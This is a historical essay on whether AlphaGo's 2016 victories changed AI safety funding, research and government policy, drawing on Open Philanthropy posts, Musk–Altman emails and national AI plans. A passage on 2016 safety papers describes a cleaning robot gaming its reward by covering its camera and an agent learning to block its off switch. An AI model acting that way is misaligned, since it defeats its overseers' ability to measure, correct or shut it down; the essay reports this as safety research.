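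That work overlapped with the AlphaGo announcements. If AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol made the advisers more optimistic about AI, it could have raised Karnofsky's estimate too, even if he never listed it as a reason. He described the conversations behind his view as largely undocumented, so outsiders can't check whether this happened. But he dated his change of mind to 2015, before the match, so the match could only have reinforced it.

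The foundation was also talking to researchers outside its circle in the weeks around the match. It asked 35 people for conversations, making a particular effort to reach sceptics, and had spoken to 25 by 6 May. Karnofsky said there were fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, though some well-known researchers who might have been sceptical declined to talk. The conversations made staff "update slightly positively" on the cause and their plans. AlphaGo may have made some of these researchers more receptive, but even so, its effect on the foundation through these conversations was small.

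In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the foundation had based the 2016 estimate "in part on the rate of progress at the time". Their account does not single out AlphaGo either, although with hindsight they could easily have presented the match as an early warning that the foundation had noticed.

### Can a funder explain itself?

People are often wrong about why they changed their minds, and a foundation has an interest in looking thoughtful, which favors crediting two years of studying expert opinion over worry about a computer's win at Go. Karnofsky also had a more specific reason to avoid emphasizing AlphaGo. He thought alarming press coverage had already exaggerated the risks, and he feared that more of it would lead to premature regulation and make AI researchers hostile. The foundation was working on how to communicate about AI during the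 same weeks. Someone with these worries might avoid linking AI risk to the most famous AI story of the year even if it had affected them.

However, Karnofsky admitted things that were less flattering than being impressed by AlphaGo. He said he had misjudged the subject for years, and that he and his colleagues might be in an "echo chamber" with their closest advisers and the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute. When the foundation made its grant to FLI, it disclosed that two of its analysts lived with MIRI's director and that MIRI's former director now worked for the foundation.

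These friendships may well have mattered more than he thought. He called his changing social circle a relatively minor factor, but people find it hard to judge such influences on themselves. If he underestimated it, the ideas-and-endorsement explanation should be revised to credit private acquaintances more and the public reception of a book less. That wouldn't strengthen the case for AlphaGo, since the friendships predated the match.

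The best check on Karnofsky's later account is the posts from June 2014, March 2015 and September 2015. They were written before AlphaGo's 2016 victory, so they can't have been written to play down its influence, and the concerns in them about expert opinion and the size of the field match what he said afterwards. They can't confirm his reasons for the final step in the spring of 2016, for which the evidence is mostly his word.

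### The Berkeley grant

The foundation's largest AI award of 2016, for Russell's centre at Berkeley, followed from that final step. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced the five-year award on 29 August. Staff had talked with Russell several times about supporting his work. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) explains that the discussions about a centre became more concrete after staff decided, "earlier this year", to make AI risk a major priority. It is unclear from that phrase whether they decided before or after AlphaGo's match.

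Open Philanthropy's staff wanted the grant to help build a field. An academic centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and consider a career in it, and Russell seemed to them more focused on the risks than any other mainstream academic of similar standing. He would not have announced the centre without substantial new money, and staff knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. They did not mention AlphaGo among their reasons. Russell, however, had told AFP in March that such fast progress made the long-term question more urgent, so the match may have influenced him more than it influenced Open Philanthropy.

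The timing of the money also has a simpler explanation. The foundation had spent 2015 hiring, roughly doubled its team, and planned to concentrate on making grants in 2016. Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, reported that its recommended grants for all causes rose from under $20 million in 2015 to over $100 million in 2016. AI risk received about $11 million of this. (The total by date of award is lower, at $6.56 million, mainly because the $11 million includes about $4.4 million for a Montreal machine learning institute and Bostrom's institute that the foundation had recommended but not yet awarded.)

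Awards for AI risk grew about 5.5 times between 2015 and 2016, close to the growth in the foundation's total giving. On the higher figure they grew about nine times, so AI risk's share of the total may have risen somewhat. But in 2016 it still received less than biosecurity (about $21 million), criminal justice reform (about $20 million), or farm animal welfare (about $15 million). Funding for farm animal welfare was up from $2.5 million in 2015, an increase that AlphaGo's victory did not drive.

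## Researchers and laboratories that cited AlphaGo as a reason

Open Philanthropy barely mentions AlphaGo in its account of its decisions, but other people said the program had affected how they thought about AI. Nearly all of them were already worried about AI, though Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, was an exception.

### Kissinger and the conference talk

In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, published in The Atlantic in June 2018, Kissinger recalled almost skipping a conference session on AI "three years ago" because the subject lay outside his usual concerns. The speaker described a program that had taught itself Go and would soon challenge international champions. Kissinger was amazed and began to wonder whether humans might go the way of the Incas when they met the Spanish. He then organised informal discussions with people from technology and the humanities, which made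 him more concerned. By 2018 he wanted a presidential commission on AI.

The capability explanation predicts responses like this one, in which someone with no earlier interest in AI hears that it can do something new, becomes worried and acts. Kissinger doesn't credit Bostrom, Musk or any other advocate.

But Kissinger's date makes it hard to credit the match. Three years before June 2018 is mid-2015, months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui and more than half a year before the public heard of it. If the date is right, he heard about the program before the public did, and the match only confirmed what the speaker had told him, though he may have been rounding. His description also fits a later program better. He says that the computer started from the basic rules and improved by playing itself, as AlphaGo Zero did in 2017, whereas the original AlphaGo first learned from human games. The speaker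 may have emphasized self-play, or Kissinger may have filled in the memory from what he had read since.

His worries overlapped only partly with those of AI safety researchers. He treated the idea of machines turning on their creators as science fiction, but he thought an AI might well misinterpret its instructions and that small deviations could grow into catastrophic ones. The rest of the essay is mostly about AI changing how people think and reaching conclusions it cannot explain.

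### People who were already worried

Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing about AI risk for more than fifteen years before the match. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016), written while the match was still going on, he used the games mainly to illustrate ideas he already held. AlphaGo chose moves that maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it did not need to build up a visible lead. Professionals watching the first two games saw an even contest and some apparent mistakes by the program. Yudkowsky suspected that Lee Sedol had been losing steadily without anyone noticing. He thought people facing a much more intelligent AI might likewise not notice anything wrong until they had lost.

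Yudkowsky also thought the result supported his side of an old argument with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had expected AI companies to advance together, trading components, while Yudkowsky had expected one project with an important insight to leap ahead, as DeepMind had done in Go.

AlphaGo's defeat in the fourth game surprised him. He added a note saying that it partly invalidated what he had written, and that machines might remain superhuman in some respects but still beatable for longer than he had thought. The defeat changed his view, but it gave nobody a new reason to start worrying.

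Yudkowsky had drawn a stronger conclusion from the announcement in January, arguing that it justified assigning significant probability to human-level AI before 2050. His readers disagreed about how much AlphaGo should change their estimates and whether it should affect their donations to MIRI. Judging by MIRI's accounts for that year, any effect on donations was small.

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) cited AlphaGo as one reason its senior staff had come to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was more likely to arrive soon than they had previously believed. DeepMind had beaten the best humans at Go without a new conceptual breakthrough, which lowered MIRI's estimate of how many breakthroughs other tasks would need. Victoria Krakovna of FLI had made the same inference a week after the match. Another reason MIRI gave was that AI research was becoming more exciting and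 better funded, and so would attract more talented people.

This is the clearest case of AlphaGo affecting the views of an AI safety organisation. Such an effect can be slow to appear in print, as MIRI's first newsletter after the match covered the result in a single line.

Other advocates used AlphaGo as one example among several. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that tries to prevent future suffering, did this in its essay *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The essay cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Atari player and the company's work on reducing the electricity used to cool data centres as signs that DeepMind's methods were becoming general. It also acknowledges that the recent progress might come from a few limited insights and soon slow down. This kind of accumulated capability news, of which AlphaGo was only a part, also influenced Karnofsky.

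| Who | When they said it | Already concerned? | What AlphaGo changed, by their own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | March 2016 | Yes, publicly since 2014 | Made the long-term question more urgent |
| Victoria Krakovna | March 2016 | Yes, co-founded FLI in 2014 | General AI might need fewer breakthroughs |
| Yudkowsky | March 2016 | Yes, since the early 2000s | Illustrated and supported views he already held |
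| Center on Long-Term Risk | November 2016 | Yes | One of several signs that AI methods were becoming general |
| MIRI | 2017 | Yes, since the early 2000s | AGI might arrive sooner |
| Kissinger | June 2018 | No | Began to worry, though apparently before the match |

AlphaGo changed when most of these people expected powerful AI to arrive, but they had concluded years earlier that it would be dangerous. A sceptic could accept the same evidence about timing and still see nothing to fear. A week after the match, Conn counted Andrew Ng among the prominent researchers who did not worry about AI as a threat to human existence, although Ng did worry about jobs. Published accounts of anyone taking up AI safety because of the match are hard to find.

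### What Musk and Altman wrote about DeepMind

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many of the emails that he, Sam Altman and their colleagues exchanged while setting up the company. These emails are better evidence than later recollections because the writers did not know what would happen next and were not writing for the public. A forum user gathered many of them, along with some that OpenAI had released, in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Others appear in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of the trial exhibits. The table lists the messages about DeepMind, and a few others, alongside the main AlphaGo dates.

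| Date | Message or event |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2015 | Altman tells Musk that humanity almost certainly can't stop itself developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first |
| 24 June 2015 | Altman proposes a lab that would treat safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk agrees |
| 5–9 October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui in private |
| November 2015 | Musk suggests calling the lab "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind |
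| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI launches |
| 2 January 2016 | Demis Hassabis objects to OpenAI's plan to give its research away |
| 27 January 2016 | The public learns of the win over Fan Hui |
| 19 February 2016 | Musk writes that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" is rising every year |
| 22 February 2016 | Musk writes that DeepMind is causing him "extreme mental stress" |
| 25 February 2016 | Altman asks Musk for $20 million a year for three years |
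| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |

The plan for OpenAI predates AlphaGo's first victory over a professional. By June 2015 Altman had a mission, a building and a list of possible governors. He had feared Google's lead from his first message about the plan, so he and Musk did not need a Go result to think Google was ahead.

OpenAI's founders could still have heard about AlphaGo in the autumn. Ilya Sutskever, whom they were recruiting from Google, was a co-author of the AlphaGo paper. The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024) reports that Nando de Freitas, who worked at DeepMind for more than a decade, rejected the emails' picture of the company and said that it had opened its labs to the founders. Musk also had dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding and found it "extremely alarming", according to Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free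 in Elon Musk's head*, a copy of an article from The Verge. The article doesn't include what Hassabis told him.

None of this shows that Musk or Altman knew about AlphaGo before the public did. Hassabis did not mention it in his email to Musk of 2 January, which Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) prints with his name restored. He congratulated Musk on landing a rocket and warned him that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem". The omission is not surprising, because the AlphaGo paper was still confidential at *Nature*.

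None of the emails in the collection between May 2015 and September 2016 mentions Go or AlphaGo, but the February messages are the most likely to reflect AlphaGo. Musk wrote them less than four weeks after the announcement, and he may well have had Go in mind when he said in the second that DeepMind is "obviously making major progress". His remark about stress came in a reply to Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, who had asked how much to offer two researchers. Musk's stated reason for paying more was the quality of DeepMind's staff.

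His forecasts don't show that AlphaGo alarmed him either. On 19 February, in an email that OpenAI has also published, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success might not pass 50% in two to three years (2018 or 2019) but would probably pass 10%. In late 2014 he had warned of something seriously dangerous between 2019 and 2024. The two forecasts are about different events, and he put no probability on the 2014 one, but the February forecast isn't obviously more pessimistic. He already expected disaster within a few years, so he had little room to become more alarmed.

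Sutskever, who knew far more about AlphaGo than Musk did, replied to him ten hours later and was much calmer. He wrote that nobody could build human-level AI yet because the key ideas were missing. Systems still needed ways to learn without labelled examples, transfer knowledge between tasks and keep learning throughout their lives, and they were bad at language. Evidently, someone could have inside knowledge of AlphaGo without concluding that DeepMind was about to succeed.

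Altman's request for money is harder to interpret. Internal Tech Emails' *The Tech Emails Files* dates it to 25 February, a month after the announcement and two weeks before the match. Altman said OpenAI would need more than he had budgeted because of salaries in the field and how fast Musk wanted to grow. Musk agreed to give the $20 million a year, with another $10 million from Altman and $5 million from other donors. If AlphaGo was a reason for Musk's hurry, it helped bring in $35 million a year, several times what the whole AI safety field spent in 2016. But Musk had already offered in November 2015 to cover whatever part of OpenAI's $1 billion other donors did not provide, and most of OpenAI's spending went to building AI rather than making it safe.

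The dates of Musk's payments are a misleading test of the match's effect. The trial's list of his contributions begins in May 2016, two months after Lee's defeat, but he and Altman had been discussing the sums since October 2015. He gave $15.4 million in 2016, less than he had agreed to.

Musk's public statements after the match also give little evidence of AlphaGo's importance. On 27 April a *New York Times* reporter asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical". As a recent example of AI going wrong, Musk cited Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which had begun to produce racist messages in March. Kissinger used the same example two years later. Tay was a small product, but it may have been more useful for arguing that AI can be dangerous because it misbehaved, whereas AlphaGo did exactly what its makers wanted.

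### Public reasons and private ones

In public, both men had pointed to ideas. Musk recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014, and Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015. In private, they wrote mostly about a competitor. The public record therefore understates how much they were thinking about one laboratory's progress, and this gives some support to the capability explanation.

The private reason depended on the public one, though, because without the belief that advanced AI was dangerous, Google's lead would have been an ordinary business problem. Altman began his email of May 2015 by asking whether anyone could stop AI, and in November Musk called AI potentially the biggest near-term threat to human existence.

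They also distrusted the people leading AI development, which neither explanation covers. Musk objected to what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Digitpatrox, Brockman testified that Musk was fixated on Hassabis and once opened a dinner conversation by asking whether Hassabis was evil. DeepMind's successes presumably increased this distrust. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes a December 2018 message in which Musk told Altman that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands and linked to a newspaper article about AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that also played chess. By then, at least, Musk was treating a board game result as a sign of how far ahead DeepMind was.

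### How the story changed in court

In April 2026 Musk gave the jury a simpler account of OpenAI's origin. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reported his testimony that Google's Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about machines. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reported him saying that OpenAI existed because of that remark. The conversation with Page may well have mattered to him, but the emails show Altman proposing the lab and Musk replying two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation". Musk was also suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, so he had an interest in presenting himself as the founder who cared about humanity.

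Few of the safety researchers and donors discussed here give AlphaGo too much credit in hindsight. This is significant because we should expect them to, since people like to explain a long process by one memorable event, such as a champion's defeat at a particular time and place.

Forgetting can instead hide AlphaGo's influence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, whose company had been following DeepMind's work, said in pre-trial testimony in September 2025 that he no longer remembered when AlphaGo's breakthroughs happened. Someone whom the match made slightly more interested in AI safety in 2016 might not remember it either, particularly if a friend or a job offer drew them further into the field soon afterwards. Testimony is therefore better at showing that AlphaGo influenced a particular person than at ruling out a small influence on many people.

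### The safety papers and teams of 2016

Research leaves a record that depends less on memory. Two well-known safety papers appeared within a few months of the match, both written largely by people who had taken up the subject earlier.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, was an attempt to turn worries about AI into problems that machine learning researchers could work on. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain wrote it with Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess. The robot could earn that reward by cleaning the room or, with less work, by covering its camera.

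"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions AlphaGo in its opening sentence, which lists Go with computer vision, video games and self-driving vehicles as areas of rapid progress. The list shows that the subject is timely, and would do so without Go. The match may have made the authors more eager to publish or their colleagues more willing to read the paper. But it can't have prompted the interest in safety of two of them, Steinhardt and Amodei, who had been advising Open Philanthropy on AI risk since 2015.

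*Safely Interruptible Agents* seems at first to be a better candidate, because Laurent Orseau, who wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute in Oxford, worked at DeepMind. They imagined a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. The robot loses some reward with each interruption, so it may learn to stay indoors even on dry days or, if it is more capable, to stop people reaching the switch. Orseau and Armstrong showed that interruptions do not bias some standard learning methods in this way, and that others can be altered to behave similarly.

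Armstrong had already worked on this problem with three MIRI researchers. Early in 2015 they published a paper on corrigibility, their word for an AI system's tendency to let people correct it or turn it off. Bostrom's circle had therefore raised the question before AlphaGo played a professional, and DeepMind provided a collaborator who could study it in learning systems.

The same is true of the Berkeley centre. Stuart Russell had won an FLI grant in July 2015 for research on giving AI systems human values, which became the centre's main subject. His remarks during the match suggest that AlphaGo added to his sense of urgency, but he already had a research programme.

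OpenAI's tax return for 2016 lists building a safety team as one of the year's accomplishments, according to The Verge. Altman had promised in June 2015 to prioritize safety in this way, so the team carried out a plan made before AlphaGo's match.

That leaves DeepMind, whose safety researchers mostly arrived at the end of 2016. Some, including Krakovna and Jan Leike, came from the existing AI safety community. By February 2017, Leike was also advising MIRI on its research (MIRI, 2017). Why DeepMind created these jobs when it did is less clear than why the researchers wanted them. Its co-founder Shane Legg had been concerned about AI risk for years, but the company's managers had also followed AlphaGo's progress in private since 2015, which may have persuaded them that safety work was urgent.

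## Government responses in South Korea, China, Britain and the United States

On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, South Korea's government announced a trillion-won programme for AI, and the president cited AlphaGo. If the match barely affected Western donors and researchers, that is probably not because news of a board game was too minor to affect anyone.

### South Korea's trillion won

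South Korean President Park Geun-hye spoke at a hastily arranged meeting with AI experts and officials, according to HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D*. She said AlphaGo had been a wake-up call and asked for faster innovation to create new industries and jobs. The government promised 1 trillion won by 2020, then worth about $840 million. Six large companies, including Samsung, Hyundai Motor and Naver, agreed to join a new private research institute with government support. *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023) quotes Park crediting the "AlphaGo shock" with teaching the country "the importance of AI before it is too late".

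The government would probably have spent most of the trillion won anyway. It was already putting 135 billion won into AI research in 2016. In *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a study of AI investment priorities from the state institute that evaluates research spending, Lee Dong-wook (이동욱) projected that the existing budget would have come to a total of 744 billion by 2020. The programme therefore added about 256 billion won, a quarter of the trillion. That is roughly $215 million, or $43 million a year, which is still more than six times Farquhar's estimate of what the whole AI safety field spent in 2016.

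In August the government also chose AI for a national strategic project worth 768 billion won. It is unclear how much of this overlaps with the trillion won. According to the same study, applicants presented existing projects as AI to win the money, so AI research may have grown less than the budgets did.

Officials could act within two days because they already had plans. On 14 March, with one game still to play, ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* reported that the science ministry was speeding up its work on an "Intelligence Information Society", including the research institute. The industry ministry was raising its yearly research budget for robots, self-driving cars and drones from 13 billion to 20 billion won. Kim's *Trend Analysis and National Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had already called for a national AI policy. Kim submitted the paper in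 mid-February, when the win over Fan Hui was already public, and a journal accepted it two days before the first game. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, traces South Korean policy of the following years partly to AlphaGo and partly to the World Economic Forum of January 2016, which popularised the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution".

South Korea had set out to match an American game-playing machine before. In 2013 it began Exobrain, a ten-year project with a budget of 107 billion won, whose first goal was software that could compete with people in a quiz. ScienceTimes (2013) noted when it reported the launch that IBM's Watson had won such a contest two years earlier.

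The match seems to have expanded and sped up a policy that was already forming. That is a large effect for five games of Go, and the evidence for it is much better than the evidence that the match influenced any Western donor, because the president gave the reason herself within days. She also used the occasion to press for labour reforms that parliament had not passed, but nobody disputes that AlphaGo provided the occasion.

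Hardly any of the money seems to have been for safety. Lee Dong-wook's study breaks down the 2016 budget by technology, type of research and use, and none of these breakdowns has a safety category. About 15% of the budget is unclassified by technology, so some safety work could be included there. Brain science got the most, 48 billion won. Machine learning, the technique behind AlphaGo, got only 3 billion, and the study recommends giving it more of the new money. Ethics and responsibility come up once, in a list of issues for a future consultative body that also includes regulation and data sharing.

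South Korea's industry ministry planned a committee to deal with moral problems and anxiety about jobs. Jobs were also the main worry in a World Bank blog post about the government's plans, *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* The post discussed unemployment, inequality and whom a driverless car should save in an accident, but not losing control of AI.

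The ETNews reporter cited a $10 million investment by Elon Musk in AI research at MIT as evidence that competition in AI was becoming fierce. This must be Musk's gift to FLI, whose president works at MIT. It was the best-known safety donation of the 2014–2015 wave, but the reporter presented it to South Korean readers as a reason to build AI faster.

### China's "Sputnik moment"

The claim about China is larger but has less evidence behind it. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many accounts say AlphaGo's victories prompted the plan, and call them China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into the space race in 1957.

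Much of this comes from two unnamed professors who had advised the government. They said in a New York Times report that the Go defeats had played a role in the government's ambitions, and Quartz relayed the report when the plan came out. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) repeated the Sputnik comparison, also crediting the Times. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, still cites the Times article for the claim that AlphaGo gave impetus to China's strategy.

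The other main source is Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who used to run Google China. In his book *AI Superpowers*, he pointed out that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game against AlphaGo in May 2017. Newsweek (2019) repeated his view that this match was the Sputnik moment, and the South China Morning Post's *'Made in China 2025'* also links China's push in AI to Ke's defeat.

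Work on the plan must have begun before Ke's match, because the eight weeks after it were very little time to write a national plan with experts from across the bureaucracy. That account of the drafting comes from *AI Policy and China* by DigiChina, a Stanford project that translated the document. It is also unclear how many people saw the games. Newsweek describes most of China watching, but Axios reported that Beijing had blocked live coverage.

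Lee Sedol's defeat, sixteen months before the 2017 plan, is a better candidate for having prompted it. The match did attract interest in China, and by the end of March 2016 Fortune (2016) was carrying a Reuters story about a Chinese team that planned to challenge AlphaGo. But China was already developing an AI policy. SPRi, a South Korean institute for software policy, lists a three-year AI plan that Chinese ministries issued in May 2016 under "Internet Plus", a government programme launched the year before. Lee's match came too soon before that plan to have produced it, if the same eight-week gap rules out Ke's match as the cause of the 2017 plan.

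American policy is an alternative explanation for what happened between the two plans. Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* names two moments that set off China's ambitions. The first was AlphaGo's win, which defence analyst Elsa Kania thought had suggested to the Chinese that AI could help make decisions in war. The second was the Obama administration's publication of three reports on AI in late 2016. An official in Beijing who wanted a national plan could point out that a rival government was writing one, which would arguably persuade a ministry more than AlphaGo's win.

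Recent scholarship puts more weight on economics. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, attribute the 2017 plan to the government's search for new sources of growth, its existing industrial policy and its success with 5G. Their account of the plan does not mention AlphaGo. Arenal, Armuña and colleagues (2025), in *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited*, likewise start from the problem that China could no longer get the growth it wanted just by adding capital and workers.

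Singer and Sheehan's omission of AlphaGo is significant because they think capability news can change Chinese policy. They describe OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 as a technological shock that showed China had fallen behind, and DeepSeek's success in 2025 as a source of new confidence. They could easily have included AlphaGo as the first example.

Funding figures support the Sputnik comparison less than they seem to. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, and Lee presents the 2017 figure as investors' response to the government's plan. But the plan came out in late July, when more than half the year had passed. Singer and Sheehan add that the plan redirected existing government venture funds. By contrast, Sputnik led the United States to create NASA.

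The story of a national awakening is also useful, both to a government that wants to mobilise its officials and to investors with Chinese start-ups to promote. Drawing on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in two Chinese cities, Meng (2023) argued in *This is China's Sputnik moment* that international investors and the Chinese state had come to talk about AI in similar terms.

The two professors originally claimed only that the defeats played a role, which is quite believable. AlphaGo probably helped people who already wanted an AI plan get their superiors' attention. There is very little evidence for the stronger claim that China would not have had such a plan without AlphaGo.

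### The American and British reviews

The White House announced four public workshops on AI on 3 May 2016, seven weeks after the match. One, held in Pittsburgh in June, was about safety and control. Two reports followed in October and a third, on automation and the economy, in December. AlphaGo may have had some influence, but the timing would also fit a response to Hawking, Musk and the open letter, or to several years of progress in deep learning.

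The White House's main October report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, considered the fear of superintelligent machines and concluded that it should have little effect on current policy. It argued that the best way to prepare for speculative long-term risks is to deal with the safety, security and privacy problems that AI already has.

The companion plan for federal research went further on safety. In SPRi's summary, safety and security make up one of its seven strategies, listed after long-term investment, collaboration between people and AI, and ethics. Its discussion of safety includes "value alignment", a phrase from Russell and others who were worried before AlphaGo, and the FLI letter had already helped bring similar language to the National Science Foundation. The way long-term safety entered American research policy therefore seems to fit the ideas-and-endorsement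 explanation better than a reaction to AlphaGo's victory in Seoul.

In Britain, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee took evidence on robotics and AI in the spring and summer of 2016 and reported in October. It thought it was too early to regulate the whole field but wanted scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions to begin at once, and it proposed a standing commission on AI. The inclusion of robotics suggests that Go was not the main interest. A mention of AlphaGo would not show that the match had prompted the inquiry, because any review of AI written that year might mention it as an example of progress, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did.

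Britain had also started funding AI before the match. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the government supported the creation of the Alan Turing Institute for data science and AI in 2015.

Neither review came with funding like South Korea's. If the match had frightened British or American officials, the reviews would have been a natural place to ask for a large safety programme.

### Building AI and making it safe

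The clearest response to AlphaGo anywhere was funding to build AI. This is good evidence that capability news leads governments to act, but not that it makes them worry about losing control of AI. The news in March 2016 was that a foreign company could do something no Korean company could. A minister who had never read Bostrom would naturally conclude from this that the country was falling behind. To conclude that AI needed restraining, the minister would also have to believe that very capable AI is dangerous, which a game of Go doesn't show.

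Singer and Sheehan found that China's leaders promote growth when they think the country is behind in technology and tighten control when they feel strong, which fits this reading. After ChatGPT's release, for instance, regulators published very strict draft rules for such systems in April 2023 but softened them by July, partly because Chinese experts and companies objected that the rules would hold the industry back. Regulators also mostly wanted to control information that might threaten the Communist Party, rather than AI systems that might escape human direction.

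Britain and the United States reacted mildly partly because AlphaGo came from a London company with an American owner, so neither government had anyone to catch up with. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race with China to the publication of China's AI plan in 2017. If AlphaGo contributed to that plan, its largest effect on American policy may have been indirect, by adding to the pressure to build AI faster.

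National rivalry can't explain the whole difference between regions, however. South Koreans were more attached to Go and to Lee Sedol, and their government had been directing money into chosen industries since the 1960s. The comparison is also uneven, because the Asian money came from ministries whose job is to promote industry, while the Western safety money came mostly from Musk and Open Philanthropy, who could give to any cause they liked. South Korea had no comparable donor who already believed in the risk. Its response shows how a government without that belief reacted to the news, but not what Musk would have done in 2015 if he had seen the progress without reading the book.

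## How much one event in 2016 can show about earlier causes

South Korea paid to build AI faster, while Western donors and researchers mostly carried out plans they had made before the match. Turning these reactions into evidence about 2014 and 2015 takes an argument with three premises:

1. If capability news was the main cause of the 2014–2015 wave, a larger milestone should have produced a further rise in concern.
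2. AlphaGo's win was a larger milestone than anything before or during the wave.
3. No distinct rise in concern followed it.

If all three premises are true, capability news was not the main cause of the wave. Spending on AI safety doubled in 2016 largely because of decisions made in 2015, so a "distinct rise" here means one beyond the growth already under way. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and there are decent grounds for doubting each one.

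### Would a larger milestone have raised concern further?

Concern may not keep rising as the news gets more impressive. Suppose someone in 2012 doubted that AI would ever become very capable, and progress in image recognition and video games over the next two years changed their mind. Capability news would have caused their concern, but a win at Go in 2016 would only have confirmed what they already believed.

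The match may also have had little effect because of saturation, meaning that earlier news of AI progress had already persuaded most of the people who could be persuaded. In a hypothetical case, if only 40 rich people were ever likely to give to AI safety, and such news had won over 35 of them by the end of 2015, the match could have added five at most. If those five spread their giving over several years and organisations, their donations would be hard to notice.

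People who were already worried, such as Stuart Russell and MIRI's senior staff, could still become more worried, but that added nobody to the field.

It is hard to believe that concern among machine learning researchers was already saturated, but a defender of the capability explanation could answer that only human-level AI would have persuaded people like LeCun and Ng. The events of 2016 can't settle whether that is true, though the reaction to ChatGPT six years later provides a little evidence.

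### Was AlphaGo the larger milestone?

AlphaGo's victory reached a far larger audience than any AI result of 2014 or 2015. Its value as evidence that dangerous AI is possible is less clear, because a computer may win a game by a method that is good for little else. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that this happens often because nobody knows in advance how hard a task will be for a computer, and the first impressive tasks computers manage tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Each success therefore shows partly that AI has improved and partly that the task was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky thought Deep Blue's win in 1997 had mostly shown that chess was easier than people had supposed.

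He thought AlphaGo was different because DeepMind had applied fairly general techniques to Go. The result also lowered his opinion of the human brain. If evolution had given people a powerful, hard-to-copy general ability to learn, he would have expected it to show in Go. But he accepted that anyone could argue in public that Go had turned out to be easy, as other tasks had.

The results of 2012 to 2014 were less famous than AlphaGo's win at Go but covered a wider range of tasks. A researcher who cared about generality might reasonably have found them more worrying, which would explain why the match changed so little.

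But if defenders of the capability explanation argue this way, their explanation covers only people who followed the research. Most newspaper readers in 2014 had never heard of DeepMind's Atari player. If winning a match that 200 million people watched was too narrow an achievement to frighten them, it is hard to see how falling error rates in image recognition could have.

The 2016 victory is also a less certain test for a few insiders who may have anticipated it, because any reaction they had to AlphaGo in the autumn of 2015 would be part of the 2014–2015 wave of concern.

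### Was there really no rise?

The evidence for this premise is stronger for donations than for press coverage. A surge in donations from frightened people would have appeared in MIRI's accounts, but several months of more fearful coverage could go unnoticed in yearly newspaper figures.

Looking at a longer period after the match allows for a delayed response, but this soon stops helping. By the end of 2017, too much else had happened for us to confidently attribute a rise in concern to Lee Sedol's defeat, or to rule out that the defeat contributed.

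Other events of 2016 weaken this test less than they might seem to. They could have hidden a real effect of AlphaGo only by reducing concern about AI risk, or drawing attention away from it, at the same time. The American presidential election may have done this in the autumn, but it did not keep reporters from covering the Go match in March. Most of the year's other AI stories, such as Microsoft's offensive chatbot and the White House workshops, were more likely to raise concern than to lower it, so they would make it harder to attribute a rise to AlphaGo.

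### An example with numbers

These doubts weaken the argument, but none refutes it. A calculation can show roughly how much they weaken it, though every input is an assumption.

Give each explanation a 50% chance to begin with. Suppose the chance of seeing no distinct rise after the match is 80% if ideas and endorsements caused the wave, and 30% if capability news did. (The earlier example about surprise used 20% for a complete shock. The 30% allows for people who half expected the result.) The chance that ideas and endorsements caused the wave, given that no rise appeared, is then

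(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 73%

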